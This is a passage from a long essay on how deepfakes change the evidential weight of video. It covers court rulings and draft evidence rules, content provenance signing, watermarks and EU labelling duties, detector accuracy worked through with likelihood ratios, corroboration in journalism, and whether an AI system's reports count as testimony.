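A year later, a defendant in the same court did raise the possibility that a video was fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises the decision of 9 October 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and she identified him as the person in the video. Police never recovered the device that made the video and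 could not establish the file's history.

The defendant argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone recorded them. The court disagreed because Iowa's rule allows circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive features and the circumstances around it. The woman's detailed identification was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what prosecutors claimed. Requiring the camera operator to testify would often protect the offender, since the person who films an abuse may well be the one committing it.

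He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which generally lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fabrications are a growing risk, but it held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question and left the conviction in place.

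If courts excluded a video because it could have been fabricated, they would have to exclude every video, including the great majority that nobody has altered. So the ruling makes sense as a rule about what jurors may see. But it doesn't mean jurors should ignore the possibility of fabrication once they have seen the video, because when fakes are common, even a flawless video is weaker evidence.

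In Rini's main examples a recording corrected what people said, but here testimony had to support the recording before any juror could watch it. The video still did more than illustrate the woman's evidence. She could vouch for the room and the hand, but she had been asleep and could not describe the abuse, so the jury had to learn about it from the video. A juror who thought she was lying about the tattoo would have had little reason to trust the video either. Cheng, like Rini, worries that members of groups that others tend to distrust may struggle to get a jury to believe them.

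### How much does a match prove?

The woman's identification is most useful for ruling out a fake made by someone who didn't know her. A stranger wouldn't know what her bedroom looked like or which tattoo to put on the hand, but someone with photographs of both could give them to a video generator. Matching details therefore narrow the list of people who could have made a fake, and they are strong evidence that the recording is real when nobody left on the list has a motive.

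New York's highest court gave such matches less weight earlier in the year. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* (2026), the majority said that the spread of deepfakes has made it "more suspect" to authenticate a clip by matching its details to someone's personal observations. Showing that the clips accurately depicted a particular place was not enough. The majority also relied on the bizarre way the clips came to light and the long time between their creation and their recovery, and held that nobody had done enough to dispel the doubts.

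The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the New York judges had specific reasons to doubt the clips and the Iowa defendant offered none. But the New York majority's remark about matching details also applies to the Iowa video, whose history nobody could trace. I think an Iowa defendant who could name someone who had both a grudge and a set of photographs would have had a much better argument.

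Federal judges have disagreed about how closely to examine the process that produced a recording when no witness can vouch for the events. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026), the trial court had admitted footage from a home security camera without testimony about the type of camera, the software or how either worked. Police got the footage from someone related to a potential suspect and did not check it against the server. The footage had gaps of a few seconds to more than 22 minutes and did not show a car running over the victim. The appeals court declined to rehear the case. A dissenting judge wrote that, because of advances in AI video, courts should be "more stringent in considering foundation", the evidence that a recording is what it seems.

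Most of that dissent would have made sense long before AI. It relies on factors that the same court set out for audio tapes in 1974, including whether the operator was competent, whether anything had been deleted and how the recording had been stored. Someone can mislead a jury by cutting 22 minutes from a genuine recording, and a judge who looks only for signs of AI generation would miss the cut.

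### Fabrications that came to light

Fabricated evidence has already reached American courts. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California trial court dismissed a lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted screenshots, audio and video testimony that it suspected were made or altered with AI. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, reports that the court itself noticed how little expression the people in the videos showed in their voices and faces, which helped make it suspicious.

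That safeguard is fragile. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that the obvious worry is what happens when such signs disappear. They have largely disappeared for at least one generator that Shykula and colleagues tested. A judge has more time than the volunteers in those tests and can order the parties to explain themselves, but is unlikely to be better at seeing the signs.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and the public learned of the fabrication only at the informant's sentencing for obstructing justice. Whether AI produced the material is still unknown. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination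 exposed it, and the docket contains no ruling on its authenticity. The defence had little chance to test the material before the indictment, because a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. By the time a defence lawyer can challenge a video, the accused may already have lost a job or spent months in custody.

Hazlett says that the few Canadian cases have mostly been criminal ones in which someone claims that credible evidence was fabricated. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, another litigator, objects that many deepfakes easily meet this standard, since a phone that is working properly can still store a fake.

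On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued guidance on digital media evidence, including evidence alleged or suspected to be AI-generated (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It gives judges checklists for evidence that the presenter acknowledges is AI-generated and for evidence whose origin the presenter does not acknowledge. *Amyda* dealt with a narrower situation, in which a party made an allegation with nothing to support it. The checklists can also help a judge who becomes suspicious when neither party has raised the issue, as happened in *Mendones*.

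### When everyone knows the video is synthetic

An AI video can distort a court's decision even when everyone knows AI made it. In *State v. Horcasitas*, a manslaughter case, the sentencing judge relied on an AI-generated depiction of the victim. Brown reports that an Arizona appeals court vacated the sentence, so a judge has to sentence the defendant again.

If a woman writes to a judge that her dead brother would have wanted a long sentence, the judge can consider how well she knew him, what he said about punishment when he was alive, and what she wants herself. If she instead presents such a video, in which software makes her brother say the same words in his voice, the judge learns nothing more about what he would have wanted, because she could have made him ask for mercy just as easily. In the terms used earlier, his face and voice have a likelihood ratio of 1. The only evidence is the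 sister's knowledge of her brother, and the video makes it easier to forget that she is the source.

Warning a judge that a dead man's likeness is synthetic may not remove its influence, since a warning didn't stop Clark and Lewandowsky's participants from relying on a deepfake. Judges have practice in disregarding material, but they can know that a speaker is synthetic and still feel that he is speaking to them. A living witness can be questioned and risks her reputation or a prosecution if she lies, but neither is true of the likeness. Families have good reasons to want a judge to know what they have lost, and genuine home videos can show how the man talked and laughed without inventing his opinion of the sentence.

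### Would new rules help?

Many American lawyers think courts already have what they need. Riana Pfefferkorn, whom Cheng quotes, expects the safeguards that courts built against earlier kinds of manipulation to prove "robust against deepfakes". Diamantis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, even though they assume that fakes will become undetectable and cost nothing to make. They criticise proposals that rely on experts to spot fakes, because those proposals work only if there is always something to spot.

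Diamantis and colleagues look to legal history for an answer. Early twentieth-century courts had to handle oral testimony, paintings and photographs, all of which people could easily falsify. Judges managed without an instrument for detecting false statements by relying on an adversarial process, in which each side questions the other's evidence and brings out the circumstances that bear on its reliability. Diamantis and colleagues expect that process to work for video too, perhaps with small procedural changes, as jurors become shrewder about what they watch.

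Cheng explains that people start with a rough idea of how often a type of evidence is false, based partly on how hard it is to forge. They accept banknotes without much thought but are warier of what witnesses say. Printed letterheads were harder to forge than handwriting until cheap colour printing made them easier. If fakes become common, jurors will trust video less and look more closely at its source. Jurors who haven't yet adjusted will make mistakes, but Cheng points out that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot a liar, and the law generally deals with such errors through cross-examination and expert evidence.

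The comparison with eyewitnesses also supports reform. Cheng acknowledges in a footnote that New Jersey's supreme court intervened rather than leaving jurors to work out for themselves that eyewitnesses are unreliable. In 2011 it required jury instructions and introduced a hearing at which judges examine identifications first. Jurors who notice that technology has changed may also adjust by the wrong amount. If they conclude that no video proves anything, they will reach the wrong verdict in many cases.

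In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, retired federal judge Paul Grimm accepted that forgery is nothing new to courts, but said they had not faced fakes before "that so many people could produce so convincingly". He and Maura Grossman propose changing the rules to admit suspected fakes only if the side offering them shows that their value as evidence outweighs the unfair prejudice they might cause. John LaMonaca would require corroboration. Delfino (2025) argues that existing methods, such as witness testimony and metadata checks, may fail to detect AI manipulation. She wants the judge to decide whether an item is genuine before the jury sees it.

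The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has written a compromise but not adopted it. Its chair sets out the text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls an item an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party does, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The judge would then exclude the 40% video described earlier, although it would pass the ordinary test.

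If this rule had applied in *Amyda*, the defendant would still have lost, because he had no evidence of fabrication. But if he had presented a credible expert report of tampering, the woman's testimony might not have been enough. According to the committee's note, a knowledgeable witness will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, since she may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. Prosecutors would have needed more evidence, perhaps the phone itself or a record of when someone sent the file.

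The draft rule is less helpful to an innocent person facing an undetectable fake. Since no expert could find a flaw in the recording, he would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as proof that he was elsewhere or that the accuser had threatened him. The draft's wording would allow courts to accept this as evidence of fabrication. But if courts came to expect a technical report, the rule would protect people only against fakes that experts could detect.

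The committee decided in May 2026 that the change wasn't warranted yet, because courts had dealt with few deepfakes. Only fifteen judges told a Federal Judicial Center survey that they had handled the issue. These numbers are weak evidence about fakes that nobody noticed, as Hazlett points out about reported cases in Canada. They are better evidence that false claims of deepfakes have not overwhelmed federal courts. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that most federal judges would not accept an objection that only calls a recording a deepfake.

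Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that its presenter acknowledges is AI output, such as a program's assessment that two artworks are similar. Expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable, but a lawyer might avoid this requirement by presenting the output through a technician who only ran the program. Under the revised draft, the lawyer would have to show that the output meets the same reliability standard, ordinarily through an expert, and give the other side notice. Some commenters saw no problem to fix yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already admitting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

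Neither draft rule would have covered the video in *Horcasitas*, even if federal rules had applied in Arizona. Rule 901(c) concerns disputes over whether an item is authentic, and the video didn't depend on anyone believing it was a real recording. Rule 707 covers machine output at trial that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it, which doesn't include a dead man's supposed wishes.

Neither rule is in force. In May the committee chose to consult technologists and lawyers before going further. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, it scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rules are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

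### Without a judge

Diamantis and colleagues chose courts as a test case for society at large, arguing that an approach that can handle undetectable fakes in court could also solve the problem of deepfakes elsewhere. I doubt that much of it would transfer, because trials rely mostly on the work of people whom ordinary viewers don't have.

A mother might see a clip of a teacher screaming at a pupil, posted by another parent in a school's group chat. In a lawsuit, somebody would have to present the clip and answer questions about it. The teacher's lawyer would have every reason to look for its weaknesses and could demand the phone that recorded it. Witnesses would testify under oath and could go to prison for lying. In the chat, the parent who posted the clip may have got it from another group, and nobody has to answer questions about it. The mother would have to do the work of both sides'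 lawyers and then of the jury.

Courts can also stop people from exploiting general doubt. The note to draft Rule 901(c) cites a case in which a judge refused to let a defendant show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In another case, a court threw out a verdict after a lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured". No court restricts the teacher's friends from making the same claim in the chat.

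The most important thing the parents lack is an agreed rule for handling doubt. In court, jurors who can't decide whether an accused person is guilty must acquit, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. Parents who dislike the teacher will expect her to prove the clip is fake, while her friends will expect her accusers to prove it is real. The two groups can therefore disagree more after watching the same clip, even if they are equally unsure about it.

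Some courtroom habits still work at home. The mother can ask anyone who calls the clip fake for a reason that applies to this clip. She can ask a child who was in the class whether the room looks right and, more usefully, whether the teacher shouted. She can look for the earliest copy and find out who posted it. Unlike a jury, she can also listen to hearsay, wait a week for more information, or never make up her mind. The teacher may not be able to wait that long, because the head could suspend her that afternoon.

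## What can vouch for a recording outside court?

The mother who has a clip of a teacher screaming at a pupil can't put anyone under oath, but she may have other ways to check the clip. The phone may have digitally signed the file, and software can look for traces of AI generation. The local newspaper might investigate, or another pupil might have filmed the same lesson. Newsrooms and platforms depend on the same kinds of evidence, and likelihood ratios measure how much each kind adds.

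### Signed records

A provenance record is information attached to a file about the device or program that made it and any later edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. The public knows these records as Content Credentials.

Suppose the pupil's phone supports the standard. When she stops filming, the phone runs the video through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody should be able to find another file with the same hash as the video. The phone then writes a statement that includes the hash, the type of device and usually the time, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links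 the public key to a named owner, such as the phone's manufacturer, and a company called a certificate authority vouches for that link.

If the pupil's brother trims the video in a program that supports the standard, the program lists the edit, calculates a new hash and signs a new record that refers to the old one. The mother could then trace the clip from the camera to the school chat. A program that doesn't support the standard breaks the chain of records, because it either drops the record or leaves one whose hash no longer matches the file.

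A valid record shows that the file hasn't changed since the last signature and that somebody with access to the key signed it, but not that the scene was real. A camera that signs its images would have signed the Cottingley girls' photographs of card fairies, and if pointed at a good enough screen, it will sign a picture of whatever is on it. The equipment can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user showed that it would sign an image it had not taken.

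Few recordings carry such a record when they reach a viewer. Leica sold the first camera that signed its pictures in 2023, Sony and Nikon followed with some professional models, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs since 2025. Most phones in use are older and sign nothing. Platforms may also fail to show viewers the record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with a valid record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was synthetic, in a description they had to open. Briefly's *A visual verification tax comes due* says platforms systematically strip contextual information from images and videos. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that publishers and platforms were still testing how labels for AI content work in real feeds in September 2026.

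This is why a missing record shows little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of genuine clips reach the school chat with a valid camera record and no fakes do. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is then 0.97 ÷ 1 = 0.97, which would lower a viewer's estimate that a clip is genuine from 50% to 49%. If phones and platforms improved until 90% of genuine clips kept their records, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the same estimate would drop from 50% to 9%. A missing record would then be serious evidence against a clip, even if the clip was genuine and came from an old phone.

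### Watermarks and the law

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image as Google's software generates it. People can't see the changes, but a matching detector can usually find them. The watermark runs through the whole image, so it can survive cropping, compression and even a screenshot, which would remove an attached record. A similar method works for audio and video.

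In exchange, SynthID carries much less information. Finding it in a file shows that one of Google's systems probably made or altered at least part of the file, but not what the system changed. The driver's sharpened number plate and a wholly invented crash could carry the same mark. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial change with a Google image editor and circulating the marked copy as proof that the photograph was fake. The absence of SynthID doesn't rule out the use of another company's generator. Ferrara notes that people can also remove or weaken watermarks, or use generators that never add them.

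The European Union now requires marks of this kind. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that day, while older systems had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this grace period has expired and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

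People and organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes. Under guidelines that the Commission adopted in July, content is a deepfake only if it resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears authentic, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before 2 August, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code to help companies comply. Companies that follow it use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This is useful because a signed record is informative but easy to strip, while a watermark holds less information but is harder to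 remove.

The law will mostly affect companies with turnover that can be fined. Someone who runs a freely available model on his own computer can leave the marks out. Suppose that marks eventually appear on 80% of the fakes in circulation and on no genuine recordings. A missing mark would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 in favour of the recording being genuine. That ratio would be correct on average but would mislead viewers about the fakes that matter most, because people who intend to deceive are the most likely to remove a mark. For a clip that could get a teacher fired, the mother should use a ratio much lower than 5.

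### Software that looks for fakes

Detection software looks for traces of fabrication in the file itself and can be used without the cooperation of whoever made the file. Two rates describe how well a detector works: its sensitivity, which is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine files it flags.

Suppose a platform runs a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate on 10,000 videos, of which 2% are fake. The detector flags 190 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine videos. Only 28% of the 680 flagged videos are fake, so if the platform deleted them all, most of the deletions would be mistakes. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, but the odds that a video was fake were only 1 to 49 before the scan. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of flagged videos that are fake to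 about 80%.

A newsroom checking a single disputed clip is in a different position, because it may already think the clip is as likely to be fake as genuine. The table compares the two situations and shows what happens if a new generator reduces sensitivity to 60%.

| Detector and setting | Chance a flagged file is fake | Chance an unflagged file is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 2% of files fake | 28% | 0.1% |
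| 60% sensitivity, 2% of files fake | 20% | 0.9% |
| 95% sensitivity, even odds | 95% | 5% |
| 60% sensitivity, even odds | 92% | 30% |

When the detector is out of date, the newsroom can still rely on a flag, but a clean result is much less reassuring. An editor who relied on the 95% in the product's brochure would think a cleared clip had a 5% chance of being fake, when the real chance was 30%.

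Detectors do fall behind in this way. According to Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*, the best commercial detectors score well on standard benchmarks but do much worse in real use, against fakes from newer generators. Researchers at the Vector Institute consider this a structural problem. One reason is that a fabricator can use a detector as a training tool, adjusting a fake until it passes. The forensics specialist Hany Farid, cited by Rini, pointed out this danger.

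Detection software is also weak on ordinary phone footage. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on a standard benchmark and on new phone videos of everyday activities. People did better than the detectors on both sets, and by a wider margin on the phone videos. Since people did poorly in most of the tests described earlier, doing worse than them is a poor result for the detectors. Combining people's judgements with the software's did improve detection, so a newsroom has reason to use both.

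Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, argues that even accurate detectors would not restore the authority of video. He reasons that because genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes, even a tiny error rate would mislabel many of them. He also worries that a detector could lend credibility to fakes it missed and to misleadingly cut videos it correctly passed as genuine. In experiments he cites, putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate.

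Harris also argues that even if a detector caught every fake, the public couldn't confirm that it had, so people could still suspect that some had got through. They would also have to believe software over their own eyes, often about politically charged clips and on the word of an industry that many of them distrust. A man who has long admired his mayor may reject the verdict that a damaging video of the mayor is genuine. Harris notes that this needn't be wishful thinking, because someone who already strongly believes that the mayor is gentle has some reason to suspect that the detector is wrong.

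Harris's last objection concerns what he calls epistemic autonomy. On his account, people can rely on others and keep their autonomy, as long as they choose whom to rely on in a way that reflects their own beliefs and values. Refusing to rely on anyone would leave them knowing very little. Doctors who use diagnostic software learn about its principles and reliability in training, but most people who saw a detector's label on a video wouldn't know how the detector worked. If they routinely accepted such labels, they would stop treating watching a video themselves as a way to find anything out.

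This objection is less convincing than the others. Harris allows that someone who knows a detector's record of success can rely on it without giving up autonomy, so part of the remedy is to test detectors on new generators and publish the results. If fakes look the same as genuine videos, people can no longer tell them apart by looking, whether or not they use a detector. Harris also grants that a detector's flag can help people who don't defer to it, because it may prompt them to look again and notice a flaw.

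### Who is showing it

Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a video's weight as evidence depends partly on its content and partly on who presents it. Viewers may reasonably doubt a flawless video from a dubious account and believe a poor one from a source they trust. He would rather people relied on sources, and thinks that as long as they trust the right ones, deepfakes do much less damage to knowledge than many fear.

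Trust in a recording depends on the security of the channel as well as on the source. In July 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people to promote a bitcoin scam, and they could have posted deepfakes instead. Harris concedes that no security measure can rule this out, but argues that getting a fake onto a trusted channel is much harder than making one, and that better security can make it harder still. A well-guarded channel lowers the chance that a convincing video of an event would reach the viewer if the event had never happened.

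Harris's advice helps viewers at home, who can trust the broadcaster. But as Diamantis and colleagues object, the broadcaster still has to judge clips from strangers, and its editors can't do that by trusting themselves. This gap is large because bystanders film much of the most important news. Trusted sources pass on the results of other checks, so they are only as reliable as those checks.

Authority is also a poor guide to which sources deserve trust. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the White House shared a digitally altered image of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, with tears added and her skin darkened. News outlets exposed the alteration, but millions of people had already seen the image. Anyone who trusted pictures because they came from official channels would have believed it.

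Careful newsrooms also make mistakes, including about what genuine footage shows. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, news organisations drew conflicting conclusions from the same bystander videos. The videos showed flames, casualties and burnt-out cars, but they couldn't show who was responsible, as CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* points out. According to Abu-Fadel, the Associated Press later amended its investigation in response to new videos but stood by its broader assessment, and the *New York Times* acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

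Such corrections help viewers, who otherwise have little idea how often a newsroom gets things wrong. It helps more when a newsroom also publishes the original clips and explains how it worked out where and when they were filmed, because outsiders can then repeat the work. Most viewers never will, but a rival newspaper might, and that possibility gives the first newsroom a reason to be careful. Rini thinks recordings put similar pressure on witnesses.

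### Several recordings of one event

A newsroom that can't trust the person who sent a clip can look for other evidence of the same event. If two clips, A and B, both show the event S, their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(A | S) / P(A | not-S)] × [P(B | S and A) / P(B | not-S and A)].

The second fraction measures what clip B adds for someone who already has clip A. If the clips are independent, A makes no difference to how likely B is, and the ratios multiply. In the earlier example, fabrication was so easy that a video of the mayor striking a protester had a ratio of only 3, which raised a viewer's probability from 5% to 13.6%. Two independent videos have a ratio of 9 and raise the probability to 32%, and three have a ratio of 27 and raise it to 59%. Several weak pieces of evidence can therefore support a belief that none could support alone.

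The calculation changes if one person could have made both clips. Suppose that if the blow never happened and clip A is fake, there is a 0.5 chance that its maker also produced a second angle. If the blow did happen, the chance of a second clip is still 0.6. The second clip then has a ratio of only 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Together the two clips have a ratio of 3.6 rather than 9, and the viewer's probability that the blow happened reaches 16% instead of 32%. Reposts of clip A add no further evidence, however many accounts share it.

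In 2016 this second calculation hardly applied to the two videos of Corey Lewandowski grabbing a reporter, because almost nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight. Police later released security footage from the Florida golf club where it happened. Trump owned the club, which made it a very unlikely source of fabricated footage against his campaign manager.

Today, fabricators would also learn from a similar campaign challenge exactly what to make. If a spokesman announces that none of the 100 cameras in the room caught the incident, anybody who wants to hurt the candidate knows which place, time, people and gesture to fake. A clip that appears the next day is therefore weaker evidence than one posted before the denial. Rini expected people in Lewandowski's position to dismiss any number of recordings as more fakery, and asked who could say they were wrong. A journalist sometimes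 could, by showing that a clip existed before anyone had a reason to fake it or that it came from somebody with the opposite motive.

Investigations of two killings in Minneapolis show how much this method can still achieve. In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and bystanders filmed both shootings. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *Minnesota Star Tribune* analysed the footage. According to Poynter (2026), government officials repeatedly gave false accounts of such events that real video later contradicted.

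The method starts with saving every relevant video immediately and in its original form, as GIJN advises. People delete posts, and a saved copy also shows that the video existed by the time it was saved. Investigators then compare the clips, for instance by matching buildings and sounds, and follow individuals from one clip to the next. In one case they could recognise a man by his haircut in several clips, but they drew no conclusion because no camera showed him for a brief period. This kind of comparison makes it hard to pass off a fabricated clip, because its maker would have to match every car, passer-by and noise in the other recordings, including those that nobody had published yet.

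That protection depends on other cameras having recorded the same scene. Poynter's writer used the AI generator Sora to make a realistic doorbell video of a masked assailant in a few minutes, and there may be no other recording of an empty porch at night to contradict such a video. Several matching videos from unknown accounts wouldn't settle the matter either because, as Harris points out, AI could produce them all. Ferrara adds that fabricators can manufacture "credible witnesses", accounts that look consistent over time and across platforms, so five accounts that report an explosion could all belong to one man. Journalists therefore need to know who filmed each clip, preferably by speaking to them, before they count the clips as independent evidence.

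Checking a picture against other evidence can miss a small alteration. The verification specialist Henk van Ess, in interviews that Abu-Fadel summarises, describes pictures that are authentic except for one changed detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. A reporter could confirm the street, the weather and the vehicles from other pictures and still be wrong about which army was there. Corroboration supports only the details that the other evidence also shows, so she would need a second picture of the badge.

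Material for such comparisons is also getting scarcer in some places where it matters most. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says there is far less open-source footage from Iran and Gaza than there was from Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. A government can make the few videos that emerge from an area easier to dismiss just by keeping cameras out.

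### Does trust only move somewhere else?

People who rely on a signed record trust the camera's manufacturer, the certificate authority and whoever decides which authorities to accept. People who rely on a detector trust those who built and tested it, and people who rely on a news report trust its editors. Recordings appealed partly because they seemed to end the chain in which Alice needs Bill to vouch for her and Bill needs Carly to vouch for him. Most of these remedies add new people to the chain. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that social norms supported trust in recordings all along.

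Moving trust from the parent who posted a clip to the camera's manufacturer can still be an improvement. The manufacturer signs millions of pictures and has no stake in whether a particular teacher shouted. It also has far more to lose than the parent, because if it were caught deliberately signing one false picture, people would doubt all the rest. But many people then depend on the same few certifiers. One flaw in a camera model can discredit every picture taken with it, and a government that controls a certificate authority could obtain signatures for its own fabrications.

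Of the ways to vouch for a recording, corroboration requires the least trust in any one person. A viewer may think each of six bystanders fairly unreliable and still believe what their videos show, if the six are different people who didn't work together. She usually has to take a journalist's word for that, but it is a narrower claim than a claim about the event itself, and other journalists can check it.

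### When people doubt whoever filmed it

If recordings become only as reliable as their makers' reputations, as Rini fears, some people will lose much more than others. She refers to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on testimonial injustice, which occurs when hearers give a speaker too little credit because they are prejudiced against people like her. Rini writes that members of marginalised groups were especially vulnerable to this in the nineteenth century.

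A calculation with invented numbers shows how video protected people from prejudice. Two women each film a police officer hitting a man. Viewers think the first, a lawyer, would have had a 1% chance of producing a convincing fake if nothing had happened. For the second, who is homeless, they put the chance at 20%, with no good reason for the difference. If the assault was real, each woman had a 60% chance of having a video of it. Dividing 60% by the chance of a fake gives a likelihood ratio of 60 for the lawyer's video and 3 for the homeless woman's, so viewers who began at even odds would be 98% sure after the first video and 75% sure after the second. When hardly anyone could fake a video, the chance of a fake was about 0.1% for both women, whatever viewers thought of their characters. Both videos would then have had a ratio of 600, so viewers prejudiced against the second woman could still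 have believed what she filmed.

Some of the substitutes would bring the difference back. The homeless woman is less likely to own a new phone that signs its files. If she fears the police, she may also want to remove any record of where and when she filmed. Detectors do worst on ordinary phone footage, which is probably all she has. A newspaper with a good reputation could vouch for her footage, but only if it takes her call and has the staff to investigate. Abu-Fadel reports that costs are rising, some news organisations are cutting specialised teams, and the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit.

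Other people's recordings would help the victim of an assault most, because viewers don't have to think well of her to believe six strangers who filmed it. But abuse often happens when no one is there to film. The reporter who recorded Junichi Fukuda was interviewing him, and nobody else could have supplied a second recording. If it happened now, she could send the file to a colleague or a time-stamping service as soon as she left. That would prove the recording existed before he denied anything, so it could not have been faked in response to his denial. It would not prove that the voice was his, so she would still need people to believe her about that.

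## Is a report from an AI system testimony?

A reporter who swears that the voice on her recording belongs to a particular official has something to lose if she is lying. When an app reports to a blind man that a van is blocking the crossing, he hears what a passer-by might have told him, but no person has risked anything by saying it.

Under the definition used so far, testimony comes from a person, so the app's sentence isn't testimony. But a definition can't settle whether the man has the same reasons to believe the app as he would have to believe a passer-by, including the reason Rini emphasises, a speaker's fear of exposure.

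### Someone has to answer for it

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine cannot testify because nobody can hold it responsible for its outputs. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it with reasons and to acting as if it were true. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that he ought to leave. In another, a trained parrot reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. Brandom says the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, and Sparrow and Flenady think the same of AI. On their view, an output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it by accepting responsibility for it. People rarely notice this need because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine already.

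Other philosophers connect assertion with responsibility. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions create commitments between particular people. A passer-by who wrongly tells the blind man that the road is clear has let him down personally, but when the app makes the same mistake, there may be no one who has let him down. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those it deals with can sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong reasons both for and against the view that chatbots can assert.

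An AI system's reports can be good evidence even when nobody vouches for them, so "evidentially worthless" goes too far. Suppose the blind man finds an app with no maker's name on an old phone, and his sister checks a thousand of its descriptions and finds 980 correct. He now has good evidence that the next one will be correct. Sparrow and Flenady can accept this, since they allow someone to observe a machine over time and form beliefs from its outputs, and they hold that person responsible. But then the evidence comes from the track record, and vouching determines who has to answer for a mistake.

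### An instrument that talks

If the app is like Brandom's parrot, the man could treat its reports as he would a thermometer reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, starts from Ernest Sosa's account of beliefs based on instruments. Sosa requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work or heard from others that it does.

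A thermometer, though, gives the user a mark on a scale, which he has to turn into a belief, while the app gives him a finished claim in a sentence, possibly one it has never produced before. The app may also go wrong in ways he could never anticipate. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge, because changes too small for people to notice can make a system misclassify a picture. Such beliefs are therefore unsafe in the sense used earlier.

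Ted Mark proposed at the same conference that a language model can work as a reporter of what some speaker would say. A user may then believe a claim if an authority on the subject has asserted it and the user has good reason to think that the model reports such assertions reliably. This fits a summary of a council meeting, which can be checked against what councillors said, but not the report about the crossing, because no authority has said anything about this van.

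### A third kind of source

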